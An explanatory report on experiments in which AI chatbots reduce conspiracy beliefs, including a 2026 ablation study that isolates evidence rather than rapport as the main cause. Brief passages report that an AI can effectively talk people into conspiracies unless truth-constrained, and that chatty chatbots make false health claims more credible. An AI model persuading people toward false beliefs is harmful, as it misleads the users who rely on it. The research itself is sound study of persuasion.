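# Facts and rapport in AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs

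## What did the 2024 study find, and what could explain it?

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people who mean harm. Psychologists have long regarded belief in such theories as a standard example of belief that evidence does not change. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that about eight minutes of conversation with an AI model lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they chose themselves by roughly a fifth. The facts that the AI supplied could have caused the drop, or it could have been something about the experience of talking to a patient and seemingly neutral machine.

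In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of the conversation produced the effect. Most or all of the effect remained when they removed the AI's apparent neutrality, its friendly framing, half of its words or the back-and-forth. About two thirds of the effect disappeared when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument. They posted a first version, *Just the facts*, as a preprint in 2025, with one experiment on 1,297 people. The 2026 paper adds a second experiment, for a total of 2,193 people.

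### The original experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024) is based on two main experiments with American adults who take online surveys for pay. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable language models, condensed the answers into a single sentence. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). In this report, the theory is the participant's "focal belief" and the rating is their "belief score". The researchers analysed only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50, because the others had no conspiracy belief to be talked out of.

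The first experiment then randomly assigned 60% of participants to the treatment group. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the groups started out alike on average, and only luck or the treatment itself could make them differ afterwards. For each participant in the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received their written reasons as the opening message, along with their belief score and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. Participants then had three rounds of exchange with it, knowing that it was an AI. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words.

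The remaining 40%, the control group, had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the original sentence again. People selected for high scores tend to score a little lower the second time even if nothing has happened to them, which is called regression to the mean. The control group shows how much of the drop this effect accounts for.

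The control conversation lowered belief very little. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. The treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

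Psychologists often express such differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers admitted only people in the upper half of the scale, so the starting scores were close together. When the spread is small, the same drop in points equals more standard deviations, so the drop in points is a safer measure of the effect.

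Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant return towards the old belief. About a third had dropped out by the second contact, though the treated participants who stayed had started with similar belief scores to those who left. Average belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell by 3 points in the treatment group, while it rose by 1.6 in the control group. In the second experiment, treated participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it.

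These numbers come from the article as *Science* first published it, and its data have since been corrected. In 2026 the journal issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had reported that their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a corrected version to the public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its main analyses cover 2,044 participants, whereas the article had reported 2,190. The reduction of about 20% and its persistence at two months both stand. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk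 conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Why it came as a surprise

Costello told Neuroscience News that he was surprised at first but became less sceptical when he read the conversations and saw how detailed the AI's replies were. The view that made the result surprising is worth taking seriously.

On this view, people take up conspiracy theories more because the theories meet psychological and social needs than because the evidence seems to support them. A theory about hidden plotters can make a frightening world feel orderly and predictable. It can make a person feel safer, or special for having seen through the official story. It can also show loyalty to a political or social group whose members share the belief. Giving up the belief would mean losing these benefits, and a fact about the melting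 point of steel does not replace them. Believers therefore have a motive to search unwelcome evidence for flaws and accept welcome evidence without scrutiny, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Conspiracy theories make this easy because believers can dismiss official denials: if the plotters control the official sources, those sources would deny the plot anyway.

The track record of debunking seemed to fit. A meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis of many studies) found that interventions reduce conspiracy beliefs modestly, with fact-checking and alternative explanations among the better methods (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*). Costello and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations for earlier interventions, a fraction of what the AI achieved. The comparison is loose, because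 many of those studies tried to protect people from conspiracy theories or tested arguments on people who had never believed them.

Costello and his co-authors thought earlier corrections might instead have failed because they were generic and thin. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A standard debunking text is not written to answer either person's reasons. A language model can draw on some information about almost every theory and fit its answer to the person, so the researchers used one to test their explanation. If psychological needs make believers impervious to evidence, better evidence should not have helped, but it did, even among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. The effect in that group was only 5.8 points, however, with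 a confidence interval that began just above zero, and someone who believes in motivated reasoning would expect roughly that weakening. The researchers allowed that needs and motives might still play some part.

In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary *Science* printed alongside the article, Bago and Bonnefon (2024) praised the size and persistence of the effect but listed reasons for caution. The participants had volunteered for a scientific study, but conspiracy believers tend to distrust scientific institutions, and in everyday life many may never agree to talk to a machine meant to change their minds. The method might also work only on beliefs that people have thought through, since the AI has nothing to answer if they have no reasons for a belief. And average belief after the conversations was still above 60 on the 100-point scale, as The Decoder pointed out.

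Bago and Bonnefon also doubted whether an AI could respond to a theory so new that its training data contained nothing about it. Later work has largely answered this doubt. The experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* took place within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 789 American adults, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that AI conversations can counter theories that are still emerging. Finally, Bago and Bonnefon warned that an AI without proper training could talk people into dubious beliefs, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later confirmed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

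### Four explanations

A defender of the older view could reasonably reply that the AI in the 2024 study may have reduced conspiracy beliefs by meeting people's needs. Besides presenting evidence, it was polite, acknowledged people's feelings, never lost its temper and seemed impartial. Costello and colleagues conceded that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, and that their design could not separate the two. The 2026 paper sorts the possible causes into four kinds.

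The researchers favour the explanation that the content of the conversations changes people's minds. The AI supplies counterevidence, meaning facts and arguments tailored to rebut the reasons a person has given. People weigh it and revise their belief, much as they would on any other subject. One participant who believed in the Illuminati told the AI that its reply was the first to have "made real, logical, sense". If content is the cause, the effect should collapse when the AI may not use evidence or argument, and it should persist when the AI presents evidence without trying to build rapport. A well-informed human should also be able to produce the effect, but people usually can't because nobody knows the relevant details of every theory a stranger might name.

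Another possibility is that people defer to the source. Many people assume that a machine is more objective than a person and has no political agenda, and the 2024 participants had been led to expect a neutral AI. They may have lowered their scores because an apparently impartial authority disagreed with them, without giving much weight to its arguments. If so, the effect should be weaker when people know the AI is trying to change their minds, and very small among people who distrust AI. Research on attitudes to machines doesn't give a clear prediction, because people prefer a computer's judgment to a human's in some experiments and judge its mistakes more harshly in others.

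The interaction itself might persuade people. A conversation with an AI is private and free of judgment, and a person who does not feel attacked has less reason to be defensive. Human precedents include deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, respectful conversations with voters on their doorsteps, and motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. A less flattering version of this explanation is that long, fluent replies wear people down over several rounds. In either case, the effect should shrink if participants expect to debate an opponent, or if they read a single message and cannot reply. The question of whether the interaction mattered came up as soon as the article appeared, and Rand responded in the NZ Herald that the AI had done just as well in a further experiment "without the niceties".

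Finally, part of the drop could be an artefact of how belief was measured. Participants wrote out their evidence before they first rated the belief. Spelling out one's reasons can expose gaps in them, so the first score may depend on when that writing took place. The sentence they rated also often contained their own evidence. For example, someone might believe that the moon landing was staged because the flag seemed to wave. After the AI explains that a rod held the flag out, they might give a low rating to "the landing was staged, as the waving flag shows" but still believe that it was staged. A control group cannot rule this out, because only the people who discussed the flag have a reason to stop treating it as evidence. If measurement explains part of the drop, the drop should shrink when people rate a sentence that leaves out their particular evidence, and it should change when they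 give their first rating before writing that evidence out.

The 2024 data already allowed a partial check of this last explanation. For 303 participants in the first experiment, the focal belief closely matched one of the 15 standard statements they had rated at the start, before anyone asked for their reasons. The treatment lowered belief in these matching statements by 12 points more than the control conversation did. This makes it unlikely that the effect is purely an artefact, but a subset of one experiment is weak evidence for ruling that out.

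### Removing one ingredient at a time

The follow-up uses ablation to choose between the explanations. Ablation is an engineering term for removing one part of a working system to see whether it still works. Suppose a clinic runs a sleep course that combines a fixed bedtime, weekly phone calls from a nurse and a cup of herbal tea, and people on the full course sleep 60 minutes longer. The clinic randomly assigns new patients to the full course or to a version with one part missing. Patients gain 61 minutes without the tea, 57 without the calls and 20 without the fixed bedtime. Most of the benefit depends on the bedtime, and neither the tea nor the calls are necessary for a large gain.

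The method could miss what the tea and the calls contribute. If both work by calming people, either one may make up for the absence of the other, and the clinic would notice their contribution only by removing both at once. The result also doesn't show whether a fixed bedtime would be enough on its own.

The three minutes lost without the phone calls could be luck or a small real benefit of the calls. For comparisons like this, the 2026 paper mostly gives credible intervals. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. If the interval for the calls ran from 5 minutes of harm to 11 minutes of benefit, the clinic could stop thinking of the nurse as the main reason the course works, but it could not conclude that she makes no difference.

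## Which parts of the conversation can be removed without losing the effect?

The 2026 paper contains two experiments, both of which kept the basic procedure of 2024. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 American adults to a close copy of the 2024 conversation or to one of seven variants, each with one feature removed or changed. In Study 2, 903 people had the full conversation, read a single message from the AI, or chatted with it about something unrelated. Before the conversation, belief scores averaged 81.8 in Study 1 and 80.7 in Study 2, so most participants were fairly sure of their theories.

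### Eight versions of one conversation

Study 1 used GPT-4. In the Baseline treatment, the researchers gave the model the participant's focal belief, belief score and reasons, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory lacked support by responding to those reasons. Before the conversation, participants read that the study was about how people and AI discuss complicated topics, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental.

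In the Just-the-Facts treatment, the researchers asked the AI to give accurate information about the state of the evidence rather than to persuade. They told it to cover the main claims behind the theory, explain why each was true or false, and respond in detail to anything the participant had claimed. In the Concise treatment, they asked it to persuade as briefly as it could, and it wrote an average of 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the Baseline treatment.

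The No Facts condition matters most for the argument, and its name is slightly misleading because it ruled out logic as well as facts. The AI again had to persuade, but the researchers forbade it to use counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking or any other appeal to reason. For example, an AI that obeyed could not point out that thousands of people would have had to keep quiet about a faked moon landing, even though anyone can work that out without looking anything up. The AI still had to make clear that it believed the theory was false, so it disagreed with participants without giving them a good reason to change their minds.

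In practice, the AI in the No Facts condition turned to analogies, stories and feelings. It compared theories about the Kennedy assassination to a game of telephone, in which a story changes with each retelling. It asked someone who blamed the American government for the 9/11 attacks to imagine the grief of the families. Sometimes it still made an argument. One participant believed that an ancient group secretly runs modern society, and the AI asked them to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret. Such lapses would tend to make No Facts more persuasive than a version with no reasoning at all, so the experiment may slightly understate how much reasoning matters.

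For the Overt and Adversarial conditions, the researchers changed what participants read beforehand but not the AI's instructions. In Overt, participants read that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy belief was not true. In Adversarial, they read that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to win the other over. Both texts still described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental, so these conditions removed less of its apparent neutrality than their names suggest.

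Abstracted Summary and Belief-First Rating test whether the drop in belief is an artefact of measurement. In Abstracted Summary, people rated a sentence that left out their evidence. For example, they rated "NASA staged the moon landing" without any mention of a waving flag. In Belief-First Rating, they gave their first score before writing out their evidence.

| Condition | What changed | People | Belief reduction in points (95% confidence interval) | Ended below the midpoint* |
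|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline treatment | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| Just-the-Facts | AI informs and has no goal of persuading | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Concise | AI writes about half as much | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 15.0% |
| Overt | Participants know the AI wants to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 14.8% |
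| Abstracted Summary | Rated sentence omits the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 19.0% |
| Belief-First Rating | First score comes before the written evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 20.3% |
| No Facts | AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

*Among participants who started above 50.

Six of the seven variants did about as well as the Baseline treatment. On average, four reduced belief somewhat more and two somewhat less, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

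No Facts was clearly weaker than the Baseline treatment, reducing belief by 7.17 points less after adjustment for starting scores (95% credible interval 2.83 to 11.39). The Bayes factor was 11.4, which means that the data are about 11 times as probable if the two conditions differ in effect as they are if they don't. A Bayes factor depends partly on how large a difference the researchers assume to be plausible before they see the data, but the conclusion held under both narrower assumptions (Bayes factor 38.5) and wider ones (9.3). People in No Facts were also about a third as likely to cross from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side.

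Length does not explain why No Facts failed. The AI wrote 829 words per conversation in that condition, considerably more than in Concise, where the effect did not appear to shrink.

The results also count against the measurement explanation. The drop was no smaller in Abstracted Summary, at 13.3 points. This check is a little weaker than it looks, because the standard procedure already told the summarising model not to focus on a person's evidence, so the two kinds of sentence may not have differed much. Belief-First Rating provides separate evidence against the explanation. People in that treatment gave their first scores before writing out their evidence. Those scores averaged 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the Baseline treatment, a difference that could be due to chance, and then fell by a similar amount.

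### How much survives without facts or reasoning?

Belief fell by 10.88 points in the Baseline treatment and by 7.17 points less in No Facts. That leaves a fall of 3.71 points, or 34% of the Baseline effect. Costello and colleagues estimate 35% from the full statistical model, with a credible interval of 1% to 72%, so the data are compatible with almost none of the effect remaining or with most of it remaining. Under the model, there is a 20% probability that No Facts keeps at least half the effect.

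Even 35% may be too high. Study 1 had no control group, so its figures include whatever drop would have happened without persuasion. In Study 2, people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic lowered their scores by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 points from both conditions leaves drops of 2.31 and 9.48 points, so the smaller is 24% of the larger. This correction is rough because the 1.4 points come from a different sample, who talked to a newer model.

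In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Costello and colleagues wrote that No Facts "yielded a null effect". In the 2026 paper, they report a drop in belief of 3.8 points, which is very unlikely to be chance when compared with no change at all, so on that comparison the revision is right. But the confidence interval for the drop begins at 1.4 points, which is about how far belief drifted in the control group of Study 2. No Facts may therefore have persuaded people a little, or it may have done no more than a chat about cats and dogs would have. The later figures support the claim that most of the effect disappears without facts, but not the preprint's suggestion that all of it does.

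A single instruction also removed specific facts, sources, logical argument and direct answers to what the person had said. Study 1 shows that these matter as a group, but it cannot show which of them matter individually.

### One message instead of a conversation

Participants could reply to the AI in every condition of Study 1. Study 2 tested whether that mattered, using GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In the Single Message condition, the AI received the same material and almost the same instruction as in the Baseline treatment. It wrote one message responding to the participant's reasons, without a question at the end, and the participant then rated the focal belief again.

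Belief fell by 14.6 points in the Baseline treatment, 11.8 in Single Message and 1.4 in the control group. Of the participants who started above the midpoint, 23.1%, 16.8% and 1.5% respectively ended below it. The small drop in the control group rules out regression to the mean as the main cause of the larger drops. Belief fell more in Baseline than in Study 1, but the two studies used different participants and different models, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.2 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

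A single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, measured against the control group (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). Under the statistical model, there is a 97% probability that the conversation worked better than the message, but only a 7% probability that its advantage exceeded 5 points.

The advantage of three rounds of replies over one message could come from the exchange itself, from the extra content, or from both, and Study 2 cannot separate them. The three rounds contained more than twice as many factual claims and let the AI answer objections that the person had not raised at first.

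More people also abandoned the full conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%), which could have made the conversation look more effective than it was if those who left were the ones it had failed to persuade. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. In that analysis, the full conversation lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control chat, and the single message by 10.3 points more.

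These results make it unlikely that a chatbot changes beliefs mainly by wearing people down. Among people who read one message and could not reply, belief still fell by more than 10 points relative to the control group. This also counts against explanations that depend on a patient exchange in which a person gradually comes to feel heard. A single message can still be courteous, so Study 2 does not test whether a friendly tone helps.

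### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The purpose of these conversations was easy to see, and the second rating question began by reminding participants that they had just talked with the AI. Some may have lowered their ratings out of politeness, without changing their beliefs.

The Overt treatment told people the AI's goal in advance, and their belief dropped by 9.1 points, slightly less than in the Baseline treatment. If politeness produced the drop, it should have been larger in Overt, since nobody had to guess the goal. This is only moderate evidence against politeness, because the announcement may have made some people more obliging and others more stubborn, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

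The No Facts condition is a harder test of the objection. In this condition, too, the AI said plainly that the theory was false, so a participant who wanted to be helpful could see which way to move the slider. Scores fell by 3.8 points. Even if politeness caused that entire drop and had an equally strong effect in the Baseline treatment, it would explain only about a third of the Baseline effect.

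A defender of the objection could answer that people oblige the researchers only when they have a respectable excuse, and that a good argument provides one. Self-reported scores cannot fully rule this out. Costello and colleagues also cite the persistence of the 2024 effect at two months, but this is limited evidence because the same researchers were asking the same people about the same belief, and a person who obliged them once could do so again. The gap between No Facts and the other conditions is better evidence that most of the change was real.

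### What the experiments could have missed

With their final group sizes, Costello and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference from the Baseline treatment only if it was at least 5.8 to 6.8 points (53% to 63% of the whole Baseline effect), depending on the condition. If the AI's apparent neutrality were responsible for a quarter of the effect, removing it would reduce the effect by about 2.7 points, and they would probably not have detected that reduction in Study 1.

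The researchers therefore calculated how large a loss they could rule out. Each of the six variants that kept the facts had a 97% or higher probability of retaining at least half the Baseline effect. They chose this lenient threshold after seeing the data. The probability of retaining at least three quarters of the effect was 95% for Just-the-Facts and Adversarial but only 68% for Overt. Overt is also the only one of the six whose 95% interval includes a loss of more than half. Knowing that the AI is trying to change your mind could weaken its influence somewhat, even though Study 1 did not detect this.

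Pooling the six variants gives a more precise estimate. On average, they reduced belief by 0.6 points more than the Baseline treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. Removing one of these features therefore weakens the effect only slightly on average, if at all. One feature could still matter even if the other five do not, and the researchers never removed two at once to test whether one had been compensating for the other.

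Study 2 was more sensitive, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points between the message and the conversation, which is 35% of the effect.

Participants gave all these scores within minutes of the AI's last message. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from the full conversations of 2024, and neither new experiment shows whether the effect of a single message lasts as long. People may forget something they read once sooner than something they argued about. If so, the conversation matters more than Study 2 suggests.

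The participants were again paid online volunteers. They signed up without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, which partly addresses the concern that only unusually open-minded believers would take part. But the analysis excluded nearly half of the 3,988 people who entered Study 1 because they named no conspiracy belief, and deeply suspicious people may well not reveal one to a university survey. Across both experiments, 56% of participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and 45% were Christian, compared with 62% of the population. The effect did not differ reliably between demographic groups, but the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

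Strongly rooted beliefs also weakened, though perhaps by less. In Study 2, the Baseline treatment lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. It lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group among the quarter of people whose friends and family were most likely to share the belief.

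## How much do rapport and trust in the AI contribute?

People in the No Facts condition might have kept their beliefs because an AI barred from giving evidence or reasons seemed evasive or cold. To check this, Costello and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rate how the AI tried to persuade people in each condition. The ratings included rapport, meaning validating the person, finding common ground and attending to the feelings behind the belief.

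### Rapport without facts, and facts without rapport

In No Facts, the AI's opening messages scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on rapport than in the Baseline treatment, a difference that could easily be chance, but belief fell only about a third as much. In Just-the-Facts, the opening messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than in the Baseline treatment, and belief fell about as much. The usual amount of rapport was therefore not enough to produce the full effect, and a large cut in rapport did not noticeably weaken it.

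In the Just-the-Facts treatment, the AI also made more factual claims, about 33 per conversation compared with 26, so the extra information might have made up for the lost warmth. The Concise treatment makes this less likely, because the AI scored 1.12 standard deviations lower on rapport there than in the Baseline treatment and made only 18 claims, yet belief did not fall any less.

In the No Facts transcripts, the AI tried to persuade participants in a friendly way without using evidence. One participant was 85% confident that the government is hiding the full truth about UFO sightings. The AI shared their sense of wonder, said that stories "can grow bigger and more intriguing as they're told and retold", and compared this to children's tales of hidden treasure. The participant's belief score fell to 10. Another participant was certain that the government and drug companies are hiding a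 cure for cancer. The AI asked them to think about "the doctors and nurses who work tirelessly", and the participant's score stayed at 100.

Drops as large as the first were unusual in the No Facts condition. The UFO message also hinted at an argument, because it gave a reason why reports of sightings might sound more impressive than the original events.

GPT-4o could rate only the wording of a message, not how the participant felt when reading it. In written comments, 24% of No Facts participants complained that the AI strayed off topic or engaged superficially, compared with 4% in the other conditions. One wrote that it "didn't really address my questions". People may not feel understood by a kind reply that doesn't address what they said, so the No Facts condition may have created less rapport than the ratings suggest.

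### Which strategies went with larger changes in belief?

The rapport score comes from a wider analysis of 16 persuasion strategies. The researchers had compiled the list for the 2024 study by repeatedly asking GPT-4 Turbo how it would talk someone out of a conspiracy belief and keeping the answers that recurred. GPT-4o rated the AI's use of each strategy as none, low, moderate or high. The ratings of many strategies tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers used principal component analysis to condense them into five components. They then estimated how much further belief fell when the AI's first message scored one standard deviation higher on a component, holding the experimental condition and the other components constant.

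| Component | No Facts compared with Baseline, in standard deviations | Just-the-Facts compared with Baseline, in standard deviations | Extra belief reduction per standard deviation, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence, including reasoned rebuttal | −1.90 | −0.17 | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) |
| Sources and experts | −0.77 | −0.31 | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.03 | −1.42 | −0.11 (−2.19 to 1.86) |
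| Stories, metaphors and examples | +1.83 | +0.13 | −1.09 (−2.85 to 0.78) |
| Harms and empathy | +0.58 | −0.47 | −0.83 (−2.61 to 0.92) |

Only the two components that concern evidence were associated with clearly larger drops in belief. The estimate for rapport is close to zero. Even at the top of its interval, the reduced rapport in Just-the-Facts would have made the drop in belief only two to three points smaller.

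This is weaker evidence than the comparison of randomly assigned conditions, because nobody assigned how much evidence or rapport each participant received. GPT-4's tactics depended on what the participant wrote. People who give specific, checkable reasons may receive more rebuttal and also be easier to persuade, so rebuttal could be associated with larger drops in belief even if it did not cause them.

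The ratings also come from one AI model judging another's writing. They seem to reflect how central rebuttal was to a message more than how many facts it contained. Within the Baseline treatment, opening messages with more factual claims tended to score lower on facts and evidence (a correlation of −0.30). The analysis used only the first message, so it would miss any rapport that grew over the three rounds.

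The sizes of the estimates deserve particular caution. Costello and colleagues used a mediation model, which tries to divide a condition's effect among the routes by which it might work. On the scale used in this model, No Facts messages scored 2.28 standard deviations lower than Baseline messages on facts and evidence. Multiplying 2.28 by 4.85 points per standard deviation gives a shortfall of 11.1 points in belief reduction through that route, and adding the other four routes brings the shortfall to 16.0. But No Facts fell short of Baseline by only 8.1 points in this analysis, and Baseline itself lowered belief by only 10.9.

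The model's sums agree only if something else about No Facts made it 7.9 points more persuasive than the Baseline treatment. More likely, the model extended a trend too far. Its estimate of the value of evidence comes from differences between messages within each condition, which are much smaller than the gap between No Facts and Baseline. The model's conclusion that evidence mattered more than rapport may still be correct, but its figures do not show how many points each contributed.

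In the 2025 preprint, Costello and colleagues named reasoning-based tactics as the only significant mediator. In the 2026 analysis, citations of sources and experts were also associated with larger drops in belief, and the data do not clearly show which of the two components mattered more. This complicates the claim that evidence explains the drops, because a citation can either give people information to weigh or lead them to defer to an official investigation or a scientific consensus. Part of the apparent effect of evidence may therefore depend on trust in the cited source, though not necessarily on trust in the AI.

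### What participants said about their own reasons

At the end of Study 1, the researchers asked people whose scores had fallen what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, and asked everyone else why they had not been persuaded. They analysed 584 answers from the first group and 474 from the second, excluding the No Facts condition. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for 15 themes.

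More than half of the people whose belief had fallen mentioned evidence, facts or logic. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness, though some described it as polite or patient. People whose belief had not fallen complained of thin evidence, repetition, bias or a general distrust of AI, and one found the AI "a little cold".

These answers fit the content explanation, but the question asked about the AI's "comments", which made such answers more likely. People are also poor judges of why they changed their minds. A calm tone might make someone more receptive without their noticing, and they would then credit the argument they remembered.

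Costello and colleagues also found errors in GPT-4o's coding. It sometimes counted a remark that evidence was missing as praise for the evidence, and sometimes counted people's restatements of their own theories in the AI's favour. The researchers concluded that such errors mostly affected the rarer combinations, such as praise from people who had not changed their minds. GPT-4o was also told whether each person's belief had fallen, which could have biased its coding. However, it was not told the person's condition, and it identified praise for evidence, facts or logic in only 5% of answers from No Facts, compared with 35% in the other conditions.

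### Does the effect depend on trust in the AI?

Before describing their theories, participants in Study 2 and in both 2024 experiments rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a scale from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues pooled data from 2,594 people in these three experiments. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.13 more points of belief reduction relative to the control group (95% credible interval 1.09 to 3.16). Relative to the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 14.1 points among people with average trust and 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average.

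In Study 2, those less trusting people, at one standard deviation below the average, had a rating of about 2.7, where 3 means "somewhat disagree", so they were not the most hostile to AI. If the trend continues in a straight line, the effect among people who strongly disagree would be about 7 points, or half the average effect. Trust seems to help, but people who trust AI may also differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade.

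An experiment that changes people's trust can separate these possibilities. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

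Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). People who had read that warning also wrote more and argued more. The warning is a tougher test of perceived neutrality than the Overt and Adversarial conditions of Study 1. The result suggests that apparent neutrality contributes to the effect, although most of the effect remains without it. However, this test covered economic misconceptions, and suspicion of the source may matter more to people who already believe conspiracy theories.

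If people defer to the AI because it is a machine, the same messages should persuade them less when they believe a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Of these, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants they would talk to an AI and others they would talk to an "expert", but everyone talked to GPT-4o for two rounds.

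Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert made no detectable difference. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. More people quit early in the expert group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that no one who quit early had changed their mind.

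The experiment makes it unlikely that the effect depends on a special deference to machines. The source could still matter, because people also have reason to trust an expert. Boissin similarly told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result did not mean "that source effects never matter".

A later experiment did find a difference, but belief fell more when people thought they were talking to a human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 people in the United States and Britain recruited for their negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Some discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, knowing that it was an AI, and their belief fell by 7.1 points. Others had the same kind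 of conversation but believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and their belief fell by about 12.9 points.

That gap may be overstated. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but had no matching reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade. In the extreme case that none of the 87 changed their minds, including them would reduce the human group's drop to about 8.8 points, not far above the AI group's.

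Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which might explain why the human label worked better. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated their partner as neutral because they had come to agree with it. Either way, the messages worked at least as well when people thought they came from a human, which is hard to explain if deference to machines causes the effect.

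### Could a warmer AI do better?

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that no condition in the 2026 paper combined the usual evidence with extra warmth. Their results show that the effect can be large without much rapport, but extra rapport might still help.

Deep canvassing, which uses doorstep conversations, gives some reason to think rapport could help. Its effects last unusually long, and some researchers credit the respectful dialogue. However, deep canvassers usually try to change attitudes, such as prejudice against a group, and correcting a factual mistake may work differently. Rapport might also matter more for how long a change lasts than for how large it is at first, but the 2026 paper did not test this.

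A chatbot's manner can affect whether people accept what it tells them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person asked one question and received a false answer, and the answers varied in how conversational they were. People found the more conversational answers more credible, even when the claim was as absurd as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy. But it is easier to accept a new claim from a chatbot than to give up a belief one has just defended.

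The evidence from debunking conversations is less favourable to warmth. Boissin and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to write in a more human-like, conversational style for some participants, and this did not detectably change the effect. Ballot and colleagues gave the AI a human-like style in both treatment groups. This made its messages less polite and more likely to risk conflict, but belief still fell in both groups. Neither experiment isolated the effect of warmth, because a human-like style is not necessarily a warm one.

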